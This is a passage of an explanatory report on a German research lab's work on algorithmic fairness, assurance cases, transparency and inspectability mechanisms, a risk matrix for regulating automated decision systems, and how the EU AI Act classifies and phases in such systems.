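The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of some of this information. It gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to gender or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough,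 and they must restrict access to the protected data and delete it afterwards. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, again with safeguards. The exception covers only work on bias, so a company cannot rely on it to use an applicant's religion in an ordinary hiring decision.

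### From groups to individuals

A system can have equal error rates for men and women and still treat particular people unfairly. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, the distance between two people's results must not exceed the distance between their characteristics. Somebody has to define the distance between characteristics, for instance by deciding how many years of experience make up for a weaker reference, and people will disagree about this.

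Haeri, Hauer and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in 2023. As Hauer explains it, a tester first compares a quality measure, such as accuracy, for all men and all women. The tester then repeats the comparison for men and women with at least five years' experience, then for those who also have a particular qualification, and so on. As the subgroups shrink, their members become more alike, so the test comes closer to comparing similar individuals.

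Hauer acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well this works in practice. A company could also choose subgroups that conceal a bias, so he wants testers to justify their choice and outsiders to be able to try others. A further difficulty is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. A firm's hiring figures could look like this:

| | Men hired | Women hired |
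|---|---|---|
| Technical jobs | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Office jobs | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All jobs | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Women do better in each type of job but worse overall, because most of them applied for the office jobs, where the firm rejected most applicants. If they chose those jobs freely, it seems reasonable to compare men and women within each type. If recruiters steered them there, that comparison hides the discrimination. The tester cannot tell from the hiring figures which happened, and has to find out another way.

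In 2021, Hauer, Johannes Kevekordes and Haeri examined several fairness measures in the context of legal disputes over hiring and concluded that no measure is sufficient to prove or disprove discrimination. Judges assess individual cases and ask whether an employer had a justification for unequal treatment. A firm that hires men and women at equal rates may still have rejected a particular woman because of her gender, and unequal rates may have a lawful explanation. A measure can still support a claim or give a court reason to look more closely.

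### Assurance cases

If no number is enough, a company needs another way to argue that its system is fair. Hauer proposes the assurance case, which safety engineers have used since at least 1965. They start with a main claim and keep dividing it into sub-claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a documented procedure. They also write down the context and assumptions the argument depends on.

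Suppose a company claims that its software treats women and men fairly when it shortlists applicants for a sales job. A small assurance case might contain three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable women and suitable men are equally likely to reach the shortlist | In a test on 2,000 past applications, the two rates differ by less than two percentage points | The recruiters who judged the past applicants did so fairly |
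| Gender alone does not change the result | Paired applications that differ only in gender, and in characteristics that depend on it, get the same result | The testers identified those characteristics correctly |
| Rejected applicants can have a person review the decision | A written procedure and records of completed reviews | Applicants know about the procedure |

The whole argument also assumes that these three concerns are the relevant ones. A critic who doubts the recruiters' past judgments can see that the first test depends on them, even if the result is good. If the company later uses the software for a different job, it can check which assumptions still hold.

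### The trial at rotable

Hauer helped try the method on a real product in fAIr by design, an Austrian research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. The product was the company rotable's software, which plans the rotations of medical students and doctors in training, who must spend a minimum time in several fields and often at several hospitals. The team consisted of two people from rotable, two technology experts from the firm Rania Wazir e.U., two people from the consultancy winnovation, and Hauer as facilitator.

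The project members first interviewed students, doctors and hospital administrators about what they considered fair. Seven concerns emerged:

- a say in the choice of hospital and department
- a guaranteed minimum stay at each hospital
- similar waiting times, so that everyone can finish training in roughly the same time
- early notice of future placements
- no disadvantage because of gender, language or personal connections
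- information about how the plans come about
- statistics that let people check whether the software meets these requirements.

Only the fifth matches what computer scientists usually mean by fairness. A team that had only picked a fairness measure might never have considered how early people learn where they will work.

After two joint meetings to learn the method, the winnovation representatives drafted an assurance case with a sub-claim for each concern. Hauer found that starting from people's concerns worked well, but the work was laborious and the team had no established practice to follow outside safety engineering. He advises others to let one person or a small group write the first draft, since the team will probably have to restructure it, and to hold later sessions with two to four people. He also prefers a facilitator who did not help develop the software and so has no reason to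 steer the discussion away from its known problems.

A weakness of the trial was that the students and doctors were interviewed but were not on the team. The winnovation consultants represented them there, so the students and doctors could name their concerns, but other people decided what evidence would satisfy them.

The project also used assurance cases more widely. Reisinger and Wazir (2024), in *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, describe work with three development teams and recommend including "challengers", people who point out whatever is unclear and could lead to unfairness. They report that some companies found it hard to learn enough about data quality and systematic testing. Their partners were small companies, start-ups and cultural or non-profit organisations, so the method's value to a large bank or employer is unknown. Their account shows that small teams can use the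 method, but it does not show that the method makes software fairer, because they did not compare these teams with others that worked without assurance cases. Wazir's own firm had also taken part in the rotable trial.

### Who chooses the values?

A well-argued assurance case can make a contestable choice of values look like a technical result. Northpointe could write one for COMPAS whose main sub-claim is that a high-risk label is equally reliable for black and white defendants. The evidence and reasoning might be sound, yet the case would leave out the people who were labelled high-risk but did not reoffend. If the company added a sub-claim that false positive rates are equal, it probably could not satisfy both.

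Hauer argues that an assurance case makes such choices visible. The team writing it has to state its assumptions, including that it has identified every relevant aspect of fairness, and others can challenge them. This is an advantage over a single percentage in a sales brochure. But this advantage depends on who writes the case, because a concern that nobody on the team raises will not appear in the diagram, and a team can easily claim that its interviews covered everything.

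Values and circumstances also change after a system goes into use. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, call for deliberation and oversight throughout a system's life, from its first requirements to its retirement. Hauer likewise expects teams to revise their assurance cases as software and circumstances change.

Neither revision nor a good facilitator gives a company the authority to decide how many harmless people a court may detain to catch one more reoffender. Under Hauer's definition of accountability, a forum must be able to question and reject that choice, which it cannot do if the company does not share the assurance case.

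## What should be disclosed, and did German policy follow the lab's advice?

A law requiring every company to disclose everything about its software would be expensive, and most of the disclosures would go unread. The lab therefore drew up a list of what developers and operators could disclose, and a scheme for deciding which systems are risky enough to justify requiring disclosure.

### The long chain of responsibilities

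The list follows an ADM system from the first plans to daily use. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms*, divide this process into eight phases, an extended version of the "long chain of responsibilities" that the lab had published in 2018. One of their examples is software that the Austrian employment service tried out to predict which unemployed people would struggle to find work. The makers and users of such a system have to settle questions like these:

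| Phase | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Requirements | What the system is for and how good it must be | Should it save money on training, or find the people who need training most? |
| B. Data collection | Which data to gather and how to measure vague concepts | For how many days must someone hold a job to count as employed? |
| C. Training data | Which cases and variables to keep, and how to label them | What should happen to records with gaps? |
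| D. Method | Which learning procedure and settings to use | Must a caseworker be able to follow the result? |
| E. Training | How to run the learning procedure | How much data should the team hold back for testing? |
| F. Quality assessment | Whether the system makes few enough errors | Which groups does it misjudge most often? |
| G. Use | Who acts on the output, and how | Can a caseworker overrule it? |
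| H. Evaluation in use | Whether the system achieves its purpose | Do more people find work? |

Different people may be responsible for each phase, so a job seeker affected by a wrong prediction would first have to find out which phase the error came from.

Hauer and colleagues list 15 transparency mechanisms, which disclose fixed information, and three inspectability mechanisms, which let outsiders examine a system themselves. Three phases show the difference:

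| Phase | Transparency mechanism | Inspectability mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| C. Training data | The developer explains who labelled the cases, and what happened when they disagreed | Outsiders examine the data, or ask for summary figures such as women's and men's average salaries |
| F. Quality assessment | The developer publishes the results of its tests and describes the test data | Outsiders enter their own cases, for instance changing an applicant's age from 23 to 65 |
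| G. Use | The operator publishes its rules on human review and objections | Outsiders send in test candidates, or ask people whether they could see and correct their data |

The three researchers know of no inspectability mechanism for the requirements phase. Outsiders can read and debate what a system is for, but they have nothing to test yet. After activists and scientists called the Austrian system discriminatory, its operator had to defend it in several public discussions. Hauer and colleagues count such disputes among the drawbacks of disclosure, although accountability requires a forum that questions the actor.

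Hauer and colleagues rate the cost of all 15 disclosures as low, of access to the data as medium and of access to the system's output as high. These ratings are estimates, and some look optimistic. Their table rates disclosing how data were collected as low-cost, but their text warns that this could be very expensive for old datasets that nobody documented. The ratings also leave out the cost of running the tests whose results a company would publish. Hauer and colleagues accept that regulators would need better figures for each sector, or even each system, before imposing duties.

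### Why published code and documents are not enough

The lab thinks that making companies publish their algorithms, as many people demand, would not tell outsiders enough about a learned system. The program that builds the system's model is often a software package that anybody can download for free. To understand how the developers got from that program to the model, an outsider also needs information that is mostly not in the code: the training data, the settings, the quality measure and sometimes the order in which the developers fed in the data.

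Even rules written by people can be too hard for a reader to follow. In their report *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Transparency and traceability of algorithm-based decision processes"), Krafft and Zweig (2019) describe how France published its tax software. The code had over 17,000 variables and was written in a specially developed language. The authorities did not supply the program needed to run it, so participants in a hackathon had to write one.

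Publication can also invite manipulation. Hauer gives the example of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking websites, which its inventors published in 1999. Website operators responded by setting up link farms, groups of sites that link to a page to make it look important.

Documents are easier to read than code, but they may be incomplete or false, and a reader without access to the system cannot check them.

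Surrogates, simple models that imitate complex ones, have a subtler weakness. A common surrogate is a decision tree, a series of questions that begins with the one that best separates, say, approved from rejected applicants. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) shows that when a system discriminates against a group, the question about membership of that group can appear far down the tree. Wilhelm and Zweig had assumed it would appear near the top.

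For example, suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and half of each group have a high income. The bank's software approves every man with a high income and nobody else. A decision tree with the single question "Is the applicant's income high?" gives the same answer as the software for 950 of the 1,000 applicants. It is wrong only about the 50 women with high incomes, but it does not include gender, even though the software rejected every woman.

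A larger tree would split on gender second. If the software also required a clean credit record, which half the applicants at each income level had, gender would drop to third place. Anyone who read only the top of the tree would miss the discrimination. Wilhelm and Zweig find that discrimination is even easier to hide when it affects only part of the group, which is the more realistic case.

### The risk matrix

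Krafft and Zweig wrote their 2019 report for the vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. They wanted to control dangerous systems without burdening harmless ones, and proposed a risk matrix with two axes:

- **Harm from wrong decisions.** This is the total harm to individuals plus any further harm to society. An upload filter that wrongly deletes a comment does little harm to its author, but many such deletions could damage public debate.
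- **The chance of a second assessment.** People may be able to switch to another provider, contest the decision or have a person review it. The tax office has a monopoly, for instance, but a taxpayer can object to an automated assessment and have an official look at it.

A system's position determines its class, and each class adds requirements to those of the classes below it. Most of the report's examples are recommender systems, which choose items to show a particular person.

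| Class | Example | Added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing advertisements | None in advance, but an investigation if there are grounds for suspicion |
| 1 | Google's search engine, as long as it personalises little | Name the learning procedure, the quality measure and the result; describe the system's role in the decision; provide an interface for black-box analysis |
| 2 | Job advertisements | Describe the training and input data; let inspectors recalculate the quality measure |
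| 3 | Election advertisements | Give inspectors the training data, and either the settings needed to repeat the training or the code; use only explainable methods |
| 4 | Possibly advertisements for untested medical treatments | Do not use a learned system, unless its benefits demonstrably outweigh the risk |

The same software could select both clothing and election advertisements. A shopper who sees an unsuitable dress loses almost nothing and can go to another shop. A system that shows some parties' advertisements too rarely could distort an election, and German broadcasting law already guarantees parties airtime for a similar reason. Krafft and Zweig therefore put the clothing system in class 0 and the election system in class 3.

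They also checked whether Google and the job site StepStone would have met the requirements. Google had published more than 150 pages on how its staff rate search results, but not the ratings themselves, and it disclosed hardly anything about its learning procedure. For StepStone, a class 2 system, they found no published information on the training data or the quality measure.

In a later article, *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König ground the matrix in agency theory, which deals with people who depend on someone else's actions but know less than that person. They look at accountability from the position of the people whose data a system processes, and use the matrix to match the available legal and technical instruments to different applications.

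### Estimating harm and drawing boundaries

A system is hard to place on the matrix before anyone knows what harm it will do. Krafft and Zweig themselves give the example of airline seating. In a survey of passengers, 35% of Ryanair customers who had not paid extra for their seats sat apart from their companions, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This seemed merely annoying until the Royal Aeronautical Society pointed out that separated families look for each other in an evacuation and can block the escape routes.

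Krafft and Zweig reply that assessors should study the whole social setting, not just the software, and reclassify a system if new evidence appears. Where information is missing, assessors should assume the worst. Under this rule, Facebook's News Feed belongs in class 2, because outsiders can hardly measure how far it personalises the news, whereas the lab had been able to measure this for Google. The rule gives companies a reason to open their systems to inspection. That reason is weaker in class 0, where no company has to provide an interface and an investigation begins only if somebody notices a problem.

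The German Informatics Society had proposed that all ADM systems be registered with a supervisory body, so regulators would at least know which systems existed. Krafft and Zweig considered this unnecessary for class 0 but were open to registration from class 3 upwards.

The same software can also fall into a different class depending on who uses it. Adults can stop YouTube from automatically selecting the next video, but a toddler in front of the screen cannot, so the same recommendations can do the toddler more harm. Krafft and Zweig conclude that a general "TÜV for algorithms", modelled on Germany's vehicle inspections, would not work, because nobody can approve a system without knowing where it will be used.

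The boundaries between classes are open to dispute because the axes have no units. Krafft and Zweig understood China's planned Citizen Score as a single state rating of each person's conduct, and they put it in the most dangerous corner. They acknowledge that the Chinese government would place the score elsewhere because the government expects it to benefit society.

As a remedy, they propose a workshop where consumer groups, companies, politicians and lawyers try to agree on a position. They report that the five classes proved stable in discussions with experts, but they wanted further workshops to test this. A workshop can expose disagreements, but its result will depend on who attends, and a company facing expensive duties has good reason to argue for a lower class.

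### The lab's influence in Germany

The lab had good access to German policymakers, but that does not prove they adopted its ideas. The consumer federation vzbv had already called for proportionate controls in 2017, and the governing parties had promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to make algorithmic decisions checkable, especially for discrimination. Krafft and Zweig cite both documents, so the general aim did not originate with them.

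Zweig's clearest formal role was on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Her slides for the commission, *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden* ("Black-box analysis methods"), include the long chain and the risk matrix. She argued that publishing code was not useful and often harmful, and that testers needed unlimited access without the provider knowing which queries were tests. The slides are evidence that the commission's members were shown the matrix, but not that it persuaded anyone.

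The Data Ethics Commission, a group of 16 experts appointed by the federal government, proposed something very similar in October 2019. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with no special rules for the lowest level and a ban for the highest. Requirements for the levels in between included disclosure, official approval and a permanent interface for regulators.

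Neither Zweig nor Krafft belonged to this commission, but Klaus Müller, the head of the vzbv, did. His organisation had published the matrix nine months earlier. That makes influence plausible, but the resemblance does not prove it, since graded regulation was a common idea. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe*, for example, also uses a matrix, but its axes are different. One is the risk from the system itself, such as its opacity, and the other is the risk from its application. An opaque dating app is rated fairly harmless because people use it voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial damage.

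The lab's clients for the Google study were six state media authorities, from Bavaria, Berlin and Brandenburg, Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland and Saxony. In 2017, the Rhineland-Palatinate authority and the state's consumer advice centre jointly demanded that companies generally disclose their criteria and data. Krafft and Zweig quote this demand in 2019 and respond by arguing for narrower disclosure, because high costs could hold back innovation.

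Hauer helped write Germany's national roadmap for AI standards, which two standards organisations, DIN and DKE, produced for the economics ministry with more than 570 participants. He served in several working groups for both editions and helped compile a glossary. He and his colleagues later cited the first edition to support several disclosures on their 2023 list. Because Hauer worked on both the roadmap and the list, their agreement is weak evidence that the lab influenced others.

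Hauer and colleagues report that many providers and users of algorithmic systems try to avoid disclosure because it can reveal trade secrets, endanger privacy or help people game a system. Some scholars think the danger of gaming is exaggerated.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has since left Germany little room for a matrix of its own. It applies directly in every member state and across most sectors, in line with Krafft and Zweig's preference for one general law over separate rules for consumers, workers and taxpayers. But it classifies systems mainly by listed uses. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have only transparency duties, and most have none.

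A company can look up its product on a list more easily than it can estimate harm to society, but the list gives a coarser result. The Act treats systems for targeting job advertisements and systems intended to influence voters as high-risk, while the matrix puts the corresponding advertisements in classes 2 and 3. Class 3 would restrict developers to explainable methods, such as single decision trees. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but it does not forbid complex models.

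The matrix's second axis partly survives. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider whether people can opt out of the result and how easily it can be corrected. The boundaries between categories are still open to argument despite the list. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) points to research showing that a system can belong to both the high-risk category and the one with transparency duties.

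In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues estimated how many AI systems the Act would affect. They took their sample from a list of AI products and projects in and from Germany on the website of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded network. Computer scientists and lawyers jointly classified the sample under the first draft of the Act, from April 2021. About 30% of the systems would have been regulated, and the rest counted as low-risk. The team often could not tell whether certain provisions applied.

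Hauer and colleagues warn in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) that the list is not representative, because it was meant to present research and industrial innovation rather than public authorities' use of AI. The sample may therefore contain too few systems for policing, migration or social benefits, several of which the Act treats as high-risk.

The European Commission's impact assessment estimated that 10% of systems were high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the draft defined high risk too broadly for the share to be that low. He asked for a new assessment because of the costs to companies. The lab's 30% can't be used to confirm or refute the Commission's estimate, because it presumably also includes systems with only transparency duties.

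*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later appliedAI Institute study of 628 German AI start-ups, concludes that the Act's effect is "broader than often assumed". The researchers used a language model to classify each firm by its riskiest application, which will put a higher share in the riskier categories than counting every application separately.

The Act is taking effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Until December 2027, German employers can use software to rank job applicants without meeting these duties, although data protection and equal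 treatment law already apply.
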